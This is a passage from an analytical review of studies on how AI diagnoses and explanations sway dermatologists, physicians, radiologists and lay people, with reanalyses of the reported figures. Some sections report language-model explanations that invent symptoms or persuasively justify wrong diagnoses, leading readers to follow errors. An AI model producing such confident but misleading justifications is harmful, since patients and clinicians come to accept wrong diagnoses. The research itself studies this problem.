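| Agreement with the AI, all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis significantly improved the clinicians' accuracy, but adding its reasons did not significantly improve it further (P = 0.34). Seeing the reasons did significantly raise their confidence and trust. The researchers report increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust, but the average ratings rose by only about 3.5%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%.

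Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, which was not significant (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9). Its size matters more when set beside agreement with right diagnoses, which the researchers don't report but which can be estimated. The AI was right on about 81% of the test images, so

overall agreement = 0.81 × agreement when right + 0.19 × agreement when wrong.

By this estimate, clinicians agreed with about 80% of the AI's correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. Discrimination would have shrunk from about 17 points to 14. The estimate is rough, but the accuracy it implies is within half a point of the clinicians' reported accuracy in both phases. The explanations seem to have made clinicians agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. There is no sign that they helped clinicians spot its errors, though the data can't exclude a small improvement.

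Chanda and colleagues also let participants say whether they would remove a lesion they considered a mole. With no AI, clinicians would have removed 74.5% of the melanomas and left 57.6% of the harmless moles alone. With the AI's diagnosis, they would have removed 90.3% of the melanomas but left only 48.8% of the moles. When the AI also gave its reasons, they would have removed 90.5% of the melanomas and left 46.0% of the moles. The researchers report no significance test for these changes, but they are consistent with clinicians becoming more confident without getting better at telling melanomas from moles.

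### Trust and shared reasoning

Because the clinicians had chosen their own reasons in the first phase, the researchers could compare them with the AI's. They measured the overlap with

overlap = 2 × number of reasons in common ÷ (number the clinician chose + number the AI gave).

If a clinician chose three features and the AI gave two, with one in common, the overlap would be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27, about the same as between two clinicians looking at the same image (0.28).

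When the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust was slightly higher where their reasons overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.09. The correlation was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.10 when both diagnosed a mole. The researchers suggest that the negative correlation arose because the AI often gave "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, as its reason for diagnosing a mole. One annotator had used this label for most moles, and many participants didn't accept it.

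Easy cases could explain the link between overlap and trust, since everyone names the same features of an obvious melanoma and trusts its diagnosis. To check this, the researchers correlated the same overlap scores with trust in the second phase, when the clinicians had not yet seen the AI's reasons. They found no correlation, which suggests that seeing familiar reasons raised trust a little.

The AI learned its reasons from dermatologists, so when it notices the same feature as a clinician, that is weaker evidence than a second, independent reader noticing it. The AI may share dermatologists' mistakes, and its reasons could then overlap heavily with theirs on the cases where both are wrong. Clinicians trusted the AI far more when they agreed with it (7.55) than when they disagreed (4.80). Their trust did not depend on the AI's own certainty, averaging 6.95 when it was sure and 6.96 when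 it wasn't, even though the screen distinguished "strong evidence" from "some evidence". An explanation in a specialist's own vocabulary can raise trust whether or not the diagnosis is right, so higher trust doesn't show that specialists have become better at catching errors.

In the version published in 2024, Chanda and colleagues present the gains in trust and confidence as showing that dermatologists are willing to adopt such systems. The ratings support that claim. The researchers also call for further study of how clinicians respond to erroneous predictions.

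### Where dermatologists looked

Much of the same team then tested an improved system on 76 dermatologists while tracking their eyes. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) showed each dermatologist 16 images, half of them melanomas, with the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they showed the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation. In this study, explanations did improve accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

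The researchers offer several reasons why this study found a gain and the earlier one did not. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, not also rate their trust and confidence. The AI was more accurate (86.5% versus 81%). The screen showed only the explanation the AI was most confident in, which was easier to take in and more likely to be correct. The last two changes would help dermatologists mainly by giving them better advice to follow.

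Practice could also have contributed, because the explanations always came second and no group saw the images twice without them. The researchers think this unlikely, citing evidence that dermatologists remember medical images poorly.

They report no separate accuracy for the images that the AI got wrong, so the overall gain could come from following more right advice, from rejecting more wrong advice, or from both. Their counts for 25 of the dermatologists, who took part on site with a dedicated eye tracker, make it possible to tell these apart. This group gave 400 answers in each phase. With explanations, they agreed with the AI 355 times instead of 342, and their accuracy implies that they were right 345 times instead of 336. Each extra agreement with a right diagnosis adds a correct answer, and each extra agreement with a wrong one removes a correct answer. If the AI's diagnoses were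 the same in both phases, then

extra agreements with right diagnoses + extra agreements with wrong diagnoses = 13

extra agreements with right diagnoses − extra agreements with wrong diagnoses = 9.

This works out to 11 extra agreements with the AI's correct diagnoses and 2 with its wrong ones. The on-site group therefore improved by following correct advice more often, and it caught slightly fewer of the AI's errors than before. In both phases, the group followed more than half of the AI's wrong diagnoses, because it agreed with the AI more often than it was right. If it had followed exactly half, those two rates would have been equal.

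These counts are small, and the on-site group's improvement was not significant by itself (P = 0.31). The other 51 dermatologists, who used webcams, improved significantly, from 77.8% to 81.0%. The same calculation isn't possible for them because the eye-tracking counts cover fewer than half of their answers.

Eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined the screen more when they disagreed with the AI. With the diagnosis alone, their eyes paused 19.6 times on images where they disagreed and 14.2 times where they agreed. With explanations, the figures were 22.7 and 16.7. Chanda and colleagues (2025) interpret the extra pauses as greater mental effort. But a dermatologist who accepts a wrong diagnosis counts as agreeing, so the cases that most needed scrutiny are in the group that received less.

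### Trust and reliance without explanations

A German experiment measured how trust relates to catching errors, but did not include explanations. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a sliding scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, the dermatologists saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and had made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions.

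| AI advice | Answers | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,237 | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Wrong | 1,115 | 51.0% | 43.9% |

The lesions with wrong advice were harder to diagnose. After advice, accuracy was about 27 points lower on these lesions than on those with right advice, but 16 points of that gap existed before anyone saw the AI's advice. Right advice raised accuracy by about 3 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. Because the AI was wrong on 21% of lesions, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy rose by only about 1 point.

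Küper and colleagues emphasise that the dermatologists rarely changed their minds. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time, but they corrected only 10.0% of their own errors when the AI was right. The researchers conclude that physicians are good at standing by their own decisions and need encouragement to consider the AI's.

Wrong advice turned 14.4% of the correct answers it contradicted into incorrect ones, while right advice corrected only 10.0% of the dermatologists' wrong answers. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which counted any rating near the middle of the scale as incorrect. A dermatologist who lowered a malignant lesion's rating from 65 to 58 out of 100 lost a correct answer, whereas one who began firmly on the wrong side had to move much further to gain one. Either way, the dermatologists were not clearly better at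 accepting good corrections than at resisting bad ones.

After the ratings, the dermatologists answered a questionnaire about their trust in the system. Those who trusted it more corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right and abandoned more correct answers when it was wrong. Both links were statistically significant but weak. The researchers state that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in the two behaviours, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%.

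We would expect this pattern if trust makes people follow all advice more often. Explanations raised trust in the melanoma study, so they could be expected to strengthen both effects. But that inference combines two separate experiments, and people answered the trust questionnaire after receiving the advice, so trusting the AI and following it may have influenced each other.

Dermatologists with more experience trusted the AI less. They gave up fewer right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones, and the AI improved their accuracy by about the same small amount as it did for colleagues with five years' experience or less. People inclined to trust technology in general also trusted this system more. Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it and liking hard mental work made no detectable difference. All of these participants worked in dermatology, whereas a 2026 study compared primary care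 physicians and lay people.

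## Primary care physicians compared with lay people

People with far less training than dermatologists also judge skin conditions, as when patients ask a chatbot about a photo of a mole or family doctors decide whom to refer to a specialist. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians the same kinds of AI explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

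### Two tasks and two AI models

The physicians had a much harder task than the lay people. After a short lesson on the warning signs of skin cancer, each lay person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each physician looked at 12 photographs of conditions such as eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and had to type in the three most likely diagnoses for each without knowing anything about the patient.

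The researchers trained separate AI models for the two tasks and did not alter their outputs, so the errors occurred naturally, but they chose the photographs to control how often errors appeared. Each lay person saw ten correct predictions and two incorrect ones, so their AI was right 83% of the time, close to its real accuracy. Each physician saw an average of 9.5 correct predictions and 2.5 incorrect ones, so their AI was right 79% of the time. That was well above its accuracy in the researchers' own tests, where it averaged 48% on the four main conditions and 14% on the 30 others.

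All participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a short text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnostic model's prediction, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons as a brief list containing only criteria it was certain of. Unlike a chain-of-thought explanation, the text therefore justified another model's answer.

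Some participants answered alone and then again with the AI's help. Others saw the AI's advice from the start and answered again after it disappeared from the screen. Only the first group gave an unaided answer, so the gains and losses below are for people who had chosen an answer before seeing the advice.

### Lay people followed the text most

AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of advice.

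| Advice | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction with similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction with language model's text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. The text had the largest effect both ways, and it still looks best overall, like explanation A in the invented example earlier. The accuracy formula gives the same overall gain for the text:

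(10 ÷ 12) × 13.4 − (2 ÷ 12) × 21.1 = 7.7 points.

Compared with the prediction alone, the text raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The text would therefore produce higher average accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. At that error rate, lay people would do better with no AI, because the prediction alone stops helping at an error rate of about 37% and the text at about 39%. A developer who chose between them by average accuracy would pick the text at any error rate where the AI was worth using.

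The differences between explanations are less certain than they appear from the ranking. Compared with the prediction alone, neither the text's extra gain nor its extra loss was statistically significant, but the gap between the two results was significantly wider, by about 11 points (p = 0.032). When a question has only two answers, that gap measures how far people moved towards the AI's answer, right or wrong. The firmest conclusion is that the text made lay people follow the AI more.

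Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, told MIT News that a wrong model hurt lay people more than a right one helped them (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because someone who is right 70% of the time alone can improve on only 30% of answers but can get worse on the other 70%. If lay people started at 70% both on the photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong, the text corrected a net 45% of their mistakes when the AI was right and made 30% of their correct answers wrong when it was not. They would then have shown some ability to tell good advice from bad. But the AI may have failed on photographs that people also found hard, in which case the text made a larger share of their correct answers wrong.

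Almost all of the overall improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which was not significant. The AI mainly helped by reassuring people about moles that had worried them, and reassurance is dangerous if the AI has missed a cancer.

### Which texts convinced lay people

Three dermatologists had rated every heatmap, set of similar photographs and text for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right and the explanation was good, the text helped lay people no more than the other explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people who read the text gained about 11 points more than those who saw a heatmap and about 9 more than those who saw similar photographs. Poor text still persuaded people to follow the AI, whereas a poor heatmap seems to have given them little reason to.

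Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's evidence for this is less direct, because it compares texts with other kinds of explanation, not vague texts with specific ones. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely described features that weren't there and more often cited a standard warning sign that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text included the phrase "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This was a fair description of the mole, and it matched one of the melanoma signs that lay people had just learned.

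Such a text can describe the picture accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. When the AI was wrong and dermatologists had rated the explanation highly, the text lowered lay people's accuracy by 12 points more than the heatmap did (p = 0.033). The difference was smaller and not significant for poorly rated explanations. Checking each statement in an explanation for accuracy would therefore not catch the most misleading texts. A reader would also need to know how often harmless moles look the same.

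Xu and colleagues suggest that the texts persuaded people because they were easier to read than a heatmap and seemed complete. A phrase such as "irregular border" may also change how someone sees an ambiguous edge. They did not test either idea. They probably made the texts more persuasive by telling GPT-4V to list only reasons for the diagnosis, which they acknowledge may have produced a confident tone. Texts that also gave reasons against the diagnosis might have misled fewer people.

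When the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence also matched their accuracy less well with the text than with other kinds of advice.

### Physicians given the same explanations

Working alone, physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and listed it among their three in 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%. The table gives the estimated gain in percentage points for each kind of advice.

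| Advice | Right diagnosis listed first | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Prediction with heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Prediction with similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Prediction with language model's text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The text, which had helped lay people most, helped physicians least on both measures. Physicians gained most from the prediction alone on the stricter measure and from the heatmap on the looser one. They gained 8.1 points less with the text than with the prediction alone, but this difference was not significant, so the ranking behind the claim that physicians did best without an explanation could be due to chance.

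When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most with any kind of advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training. But physicians who were right 11.5% of the time couldn't lose more than 11.5 points, and the lay people's losses were all larger than that. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also show no loss. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how often physicians accepted wrong advice, which would require counting how often they listed the AI's wrong diagnosis.

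The 153 physicians were also spread over eight conditions, or about 19 in each. At 2.5 wrong predictions per physician, each condition produced roughly 48 answers on cases with wrong advice, of which only five or six would have been right without AI. If the advice had made half of those answers wrong, only about three would have been lost, too few to detect.

The physicians rejected much correct advice. If they had copied the AI's diagnosis, their first choice would have been right 79% of the time. They put the AI's correct diagnosis first in at most 42% of the cases it got right, a limit that assumes all their correct first choices came from those cases. Their resistance to wrong advice may have been part of a general reluctance to put the AI's answer ahead of their own, which is under-reliance when the AI is more accurate than its user. That caution would have been wise at the model's real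 accuracy, but with these chosen photographs it made them miss many correct diagnoses.

Xu and colleagues suggest that primary care physicians may also adopt a weak AI's mistakes, especially on difficult images. They cite an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and others, in which physicians used an AI that was right either 84% or 47% of the time. The gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin narrowed with the better AI and widened with the weaker one.

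The text did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence was more closely related to their accuracy if they saw it (a correlation of 0.49) than if they worked alone (0.08). The written reasons may have helped them judge how sure to be without making them more accurate. With so few physicians in each condition, this result needs repeating.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department of biomedical informatics at Columbia, describes the order of advice as a weak point for the physicians, reporting that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a judgement.

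The statistical support for this is weak. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave no right final answers on the photographs the AI got wrong. Showing the AI first raised the share of lay people who were deferential by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment for other characteristics. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, with the language model's text. After adjustment, it was 12 points and not significant (p = 0.15).

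Final overall accuracy was about the same under both arrangements in both groups. Deference could still have differed, because people who follow the AI more gain accuracy on the many photographs it gets right and lose it on the few it gets wrong. Participants who saw the AI's advice first kept nearly the same accuracy when they answered again without it, rather than returning to the accuracy of people working alone.

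The lay people who lost 21 points with the text had all given their own answer beforehand, so answering first did not protect them.

The definition of deference causes another problem. Xu and colleagues report that deferential lay people started with lower accuracy (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others) and conclude that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But anyone who misjudged both photographs that the AI got wrong from the start, and never changed their mind, also counts as deferential. The 6.7-point gap is less than one photograph in 12. People who get at least one of those two photographs right will tend to score higher overall, so some of the link between low skill and deference is built into the measure.

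### General practitioners who followed wrong readings

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of British general practitioners (GPs), found much less resistance to bad advice. In April and May 2020, 50 GPs viewed photographs of ten skin lesions, each with a short patient history. They picked a diagnosis from a list and chose a plan, such as urgent referral or discharge with advice, then saw a reading from a fictitious AI and could change their answers.

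The AI was right about eight lesions, five of them easy and three hard to interpret. It misclassified the other two, one harmless lesion as malignant and one malignant lesion as harmless. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the AI's reading.

| Lesions | Correct diagnosis | Correct plan | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cases, AI right | 73.6% → 86.8% | 82.4% → 90.0% | +12.7 points |
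| Uncertain cases, AI right | 37.5% → 54.0% | 44.0% → 62.5% | +1.5 points |
| AI wrong | 46% → 22% | 54% → 25% | +5.7 points |

The GPs' diagnostic accuracy fell by 24 percentage points when the AI's reading was wrong. They made about half as many correct diagnoses as before and chose the right plan less than half as often. The AI called one malignant lesion harmless, and a GP who accepted that reading might send a patient with cancer home. The GPs' confidence rose slightly after the wrong readings, but not significantly. Micocci and colleagues suggest that some GPs had doubts, although most still went along with the AI.

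By the researchers' measure, only five of the GPs (10%) resisted the wrong readings when choosing a diagnosis, and seven (14%) when choosing a plan. These GPs were more likely to use a dermatoscope regularly and felt more confident in dermatology. Age, training courses and general trust in new technology made no clear difference. Groups this small can't establish much, and the researchers called the study a pilot. It also included only two wrong readings, the same two for everyone, so the 24-point loss could be due largely to those particular lesions.

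### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably how far the doctors' accuracy could fall. The GPs were right about 46% of the lesions the AI misread before they saw its advice, while the physicians in the later study were right only 11.5% of the time overall. If wrong advice had also made the physicians abandon half of their correct answers, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 6 points. Doctors in the two studies may therefore have been equally susceptible, but the studies don't show that they were.

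The form of the answer also mattered. GPs had to choose one diagnosis and one plan, so accepting the AI's diagnosis meant giving up their own. Physicians who typed three diagnoses could keep their own first and add the AI's below it. Many seem to have done this, since the share of cases with the right diagnosis in second or third place rose from about 5% to 27%. Like the sepsis physicians who adapted a recommended treatment, they could use the advice without committing to it. Doctors on a ward can also keep several diagnoses in mind, but they have to choose when they order treatment.

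Differences between the samples explain little of the difference in results between the GPs and the physicians. Both groups had an average age of about 34, and most of the GPs had under five years' experience, while the physicians averaged six. The timing of the advice doesn't explain it either, since the GPs and the physicians who resisted wrong advice all answered before seeing the AI's advice.

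The later physicians may have been warier because they took part in 2024, when chatbots were familiar and their mistakes well known, but neither study tested this. The lay people took part in the same year and readily followed wrong advice, so familiarity with chatbots can't have been enough by itself to make people wary. The GPs had been told that the exercise was a simulation, and Micocci and colleagues say that participants knew no real AI was involved, which should have made the readings easier to dismiss.

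### What kind of expertise protects

Orson Xu, the lead author, told MIT News that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the lay results well but the physicians' results less well, because the diagnosis the physicians had in mind was usually wrong. They can't often have caught the AI's errors by knowing the right answer. At most, they knew enough to find some of its suggestions unlikely.

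Because the lay people and physicians had different tasks, Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the physicians' photographs to 320 medical students. The physicians were 6.7 points less likely than the students to be deferential. Among participants with the same role, those who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less. Knowledge of the subject therefore made at least as much difference as being a qualified doctor. People who did better on a short reasoning test were also less deferential.

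Columbia DBMI says that resilience rose directly with clinical experience, but the adjusted figures show a less consistent pattern. Compared with participants who had one to three years of medical experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16 points less likely to be deferential, but those with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely, which was not significant. Because the definition of deferential includes anyone who misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong, these comparisons also partly measure who could diagnose the photographs on their own.

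That last problem matters less when deciding whom to trust to check an AI, because a person who can't diagnose a photograph alone can hardly correct a wrong diagnosis of it, whether or not the AI influenced them. The GPs were qualified doctors and lost 24 points to wrong AI readings, while dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment lost 7 points on a similar judgement. The few GPs who resisted were the ones who regularly examined skin closely. These comparisons involve different tasks and small samples, but they all suggest that familiarity with the condition in question protects clinicians, and a professional title does not guarantee it. A family doctor who may recognise eczema at once but never have seen a skin lymphoma could check the AI well for one patient and poorly for the next.

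## Radiologists reading a language model's reasoning

Specialists should be better than family doctors at checking AI advice in their own field, and checking should be easier when the AI explains its reasoning in words. The best evidence for this comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who tested GPT-4's advice with 101 American radiologists. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning got 12.2 percentage points more cases right than those without AI. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but in their data, radiologists who read it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a short answer.

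### Three doctors in 2023

An earlier study had suggested that written explanations mainly make doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) showed three experienced doctors 500 pairs of patient complaints and diagnoses from a Russian medical dataset and asked whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis. In the first stage, each pair came with an explanation written by OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo language model. In the second, the doctors judged nearly all the same pairs without explanations.

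Each of the three doctors accepted more diagnoses with explanations than without them (426 vs. 399, 397 vs. 378, and 455 vs. 414). The differences were all statistically significant and ranged from about 4 to 9 percentage points.

This doesn't show that the explanations misled anyone. The patients' own doctors had recorded the diagnoses, so most were presumably right. The stage with explanations also always came first. But the researchers had told the model to explain why the complaints fitted the diagnosis, so it would probably have argued for a wrong diagnosis just as readily.

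The doctors also disagreed about which explanations were faulty. All three accepted the diagnosis in 388 pairs. At least one doctor found an error in 115 of those explanations (30%), but two or more found one in only 20 (5%). Umerenkov and colleagues found that when only one doctor objected, the objection was often valid and the other two had missed the problem. A medically trained member of the team then reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had faulted and counted 24 cases of invented symptoms, whereas the doctors' comments had mentioned 12. Invented symptoms should be among the easiest errors to catch, because the reader can compare the explanation with the list of complaints.

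### Four groups and twenty cases

Spitzer and colleagues took their 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz published by the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a patient description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from the quiz's options.

The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. A control group had no AI. The other three each saw one type of output: a plain answer, a list of five diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, or a chain-of-thought explanation leading to a single diagnosis. The plain answers averaged 63 words, and some included a brief rationale or restated the case. The ranked lists averaged 209 words and the chains of thought 189.

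| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the top answer, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the control group. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the plain-answer group (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than the ranked-list group (3.2 to 16.3). Radiologists in the three AI groups found the advice about equally helpful, so they didn't notice the difference the format seemed to make.

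The chain-of-thought group's lead over the plain-answer group matters more for judging explanations than its lead over the control group, but it is less secure. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the AI's output and the radiologists' answers, the lead over the control group shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6. The lead over the plain-answer group fell to 2.5 points, for which they report no significance test. This adjustment may be too severe, since detailed reasoning is bound to be longer than a short answer. In another analysis, which adjusted for characteristics such as experience and IT skills, they report a lead over the plain-answer group of 7.0 points, which was not significant (P = 0.081). But they report exactly the same figures for a comparison with the control group, so it is unclear which comparison the figures describe.

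The groups were also small, and no radiologist diagnosed cases both with and without AI. If the 23 people in the chain-of-thought group happened to be slightly better radiologists, the difference would look like an effect of the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 didn't finish, and the article doesn't report which groups they were in.

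### Following wrong diagnoses

The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place, so the radiologists saw wrong diagnoses in about five cases with the plain answer, seven with the ranked list (judged by its top entry) and four with the chain of thought. They also classed each explanation as correct or incorrect and measured adherence for each combination of diagnosis and explanation.

| Group | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
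|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the chain of thought 30.4% of the time, the plain answer 30.6%, and the ranked list 80.0%. The chain of thought gave them a large advantage in rejecting errors over the ranked list, but no visible advantage over the plain answer.

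Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless say the main mechanism was that radiologists were better able to judge whether the AI was correct, a conclusion they base mostly on the comparison with the ranked list. In a press release, LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, goes further and warns that short answers, as well as bare lists, can encourage misplaced confidence. The adherence figures support that warning for lists but not for short answers.

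There are too few data to rule out a modest benefit from the chain of thought. The chain-of-thought group gave 92 answers to cases with a wrong diagnosis, and 28 of them matched that diagnosis. The percentages for the plain-answer group imply 34 matches in 120 answers, or 28.3%. If every answer is treated as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points in favour of the chain of thought to 15 points against it. The real uncertainty is larger because the answers come from only four cases in one group and five in the other.

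The article doesn't report the control group's accuracy on the cases GPT-4 got wrong, so these percentages don't show how many radiologists the AI misled.

### Where the extra right answers came from

The same figures make it possible to trace the 7.2-point lead over the plain answer. A radiologist can be right by following a right diagnosis from the AI, or by finding the right diagnosis when the AI is wrong. The contribution of the former to a group's accuracy is

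right answers from following the AI = AI's accuracy × adherence to its right diagnoses.

Adherence to right diagnoses has to be averaged over the cases with correct and incorrect explanations. The article doesn't state how many cases of each kind there were, but the percentages fit only one division. Of the 15 right plain answers, 13 had correct explanations and two had incorrect ones, which makes average adherence 88.9%. The 16 right chain-of-thought diagnoses were split eight and eight, which makes it 92.4%. The contributions are then

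plain answer: 75% × 88.9% = 66.7%

chain of thought: 80% × 92.4% = 73.9%.

The 7.2-point difference accounts for the chain-of-thought group's entire lead, so the cases GPT-4 got wrong must have added about the same number of points to both groups' accuracy. The chain-of-thought group saw four such cases and the other group saw five, so the chain-of-thought group may still have been right slightly more often per case.

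About 4.5 of the 7.2 points come from the AI being right more often, and about 2.7 from radiologists following it more often when it was right. The larger part depends on a single case, because GPT-4 got 16 right with the chain of thought and 15 with the plain answer. The researchers found no significant difference between the two (P = 0.705). They also ran GPT-4 at a setting that makes its output vary between runs, so another run might have removed or reversed the difference.

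Radiologists who reject a wrong diagnosis also don't always find the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. If so, the chain-of-thought group scored below the 80% it would have reached by copying every GPT-4 answer, and therefore gave fewer than 28 right diagnoses in the 92 answers where the AI was wrong. These radiologists rejected the AI's diagnosis in 64 of those answers, so more than half of the rejections replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

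The quality of the reasoning doesn't seem to have influenced the radiologists much either. The researchers classed the explanations for half of GPT-4's right chain-of-thought diagnoses as incorrect, yet radiologists followed those diagnoses at about the same rate as the others (94.0% against 90.8%). They may have spotted the faulty steps but known from the images that the diagnosis was right, or they may have skimmed the reasoning and looked mainly at the conclusion. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers also observe that the correctness of the explanation had only a limited effect on adherence.

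### Why a ranked list might narrow thinking

Spitzer and colleagues had reason to expect the ranked list to do well. Doctors are taught to write down a differential diagnosis so they don't settle on their first idea, and a list of five should remind them of conditions they had overlooked.

Spitzer and colleagues think it did poorly because a list of named options limits what people consider. They cite research by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and others on fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure. People tend to think such a diagram is complete even when it leaves out important causes, and Spitzer and colleagues argue that this illusion grows stronger with more branches. A radiologist given five diagnoses may therefore choose the best of them, even if none fits the patient well. A radiologist given one diagnosis and an argument for it has no others to choose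 from, and has to think of an alternative if the argument fails. Similarly, when the AI offered options to the sepsis physicians described earlier, they chose from the list more often than they reworked it.

The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it fits only some of the errors. An illusion of completeness would do harm in the four of the 20 cases where GPT-4's list omitted the right diagnosis. In three others, the right diagnosis was second on the list, so a radiologist who chose the top entry had seen the right answer and passed over it. That looks more like deference to the ranking than a failure to think beyond the list.

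The way the researchers counted may also have inflated the 80.0%. The article states that this figure measures adherence to the top diagnosis, which was right in 13 cases and wrong in seven. But with 30 radiologists, no division of 13 cases can produce both adherence figures for right diagnoses, 87.7% and 75.0%. Dividing 16 cases into ten and six produces both exactly, and 16 lists contained the right diagnosis somewhere among their five entries. The researchers may therefore have counted a list as wrong only when all five entries were wrong. If they also counted any listed diagnosis as following the AI, radiologists had five ways to follow a wrong list and only one way to follow a wrong plain answer, and some of the gap between 80% and 30% would come from the counting. The article reports that the findings were consistent when the researchers considered all five entries, but it doesn't resolve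 the mismatch.

Radiologists shown the ranked list were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than without AI, although four in five lists contained the right diagnosis. This poor result does not depend on how the researchers defined adherence. If radiologists had reliably recognised the right diagnosis in the list, they would have been right about 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the format may suit more accurate models.

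Other research suggests that lists can help some readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a study in which GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from a neuroradiologist's written description of the images. Less experienced readers benefited most and experts only slightly. In one case, neither of the two readers who saw the model's correct diagnosis benefited from it. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial were closer to the experts, which may be another reason the list helped them so little.

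### The researchers' answer on model accuracy

GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the chain-of-thought group's advantage could come from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues defend this difference in accuracy as true to real use, which is a good reason to measure the combined effect. But the combined effect doesn't show whether reading the reasoning makes a doctor better at judging a given diagnosis.

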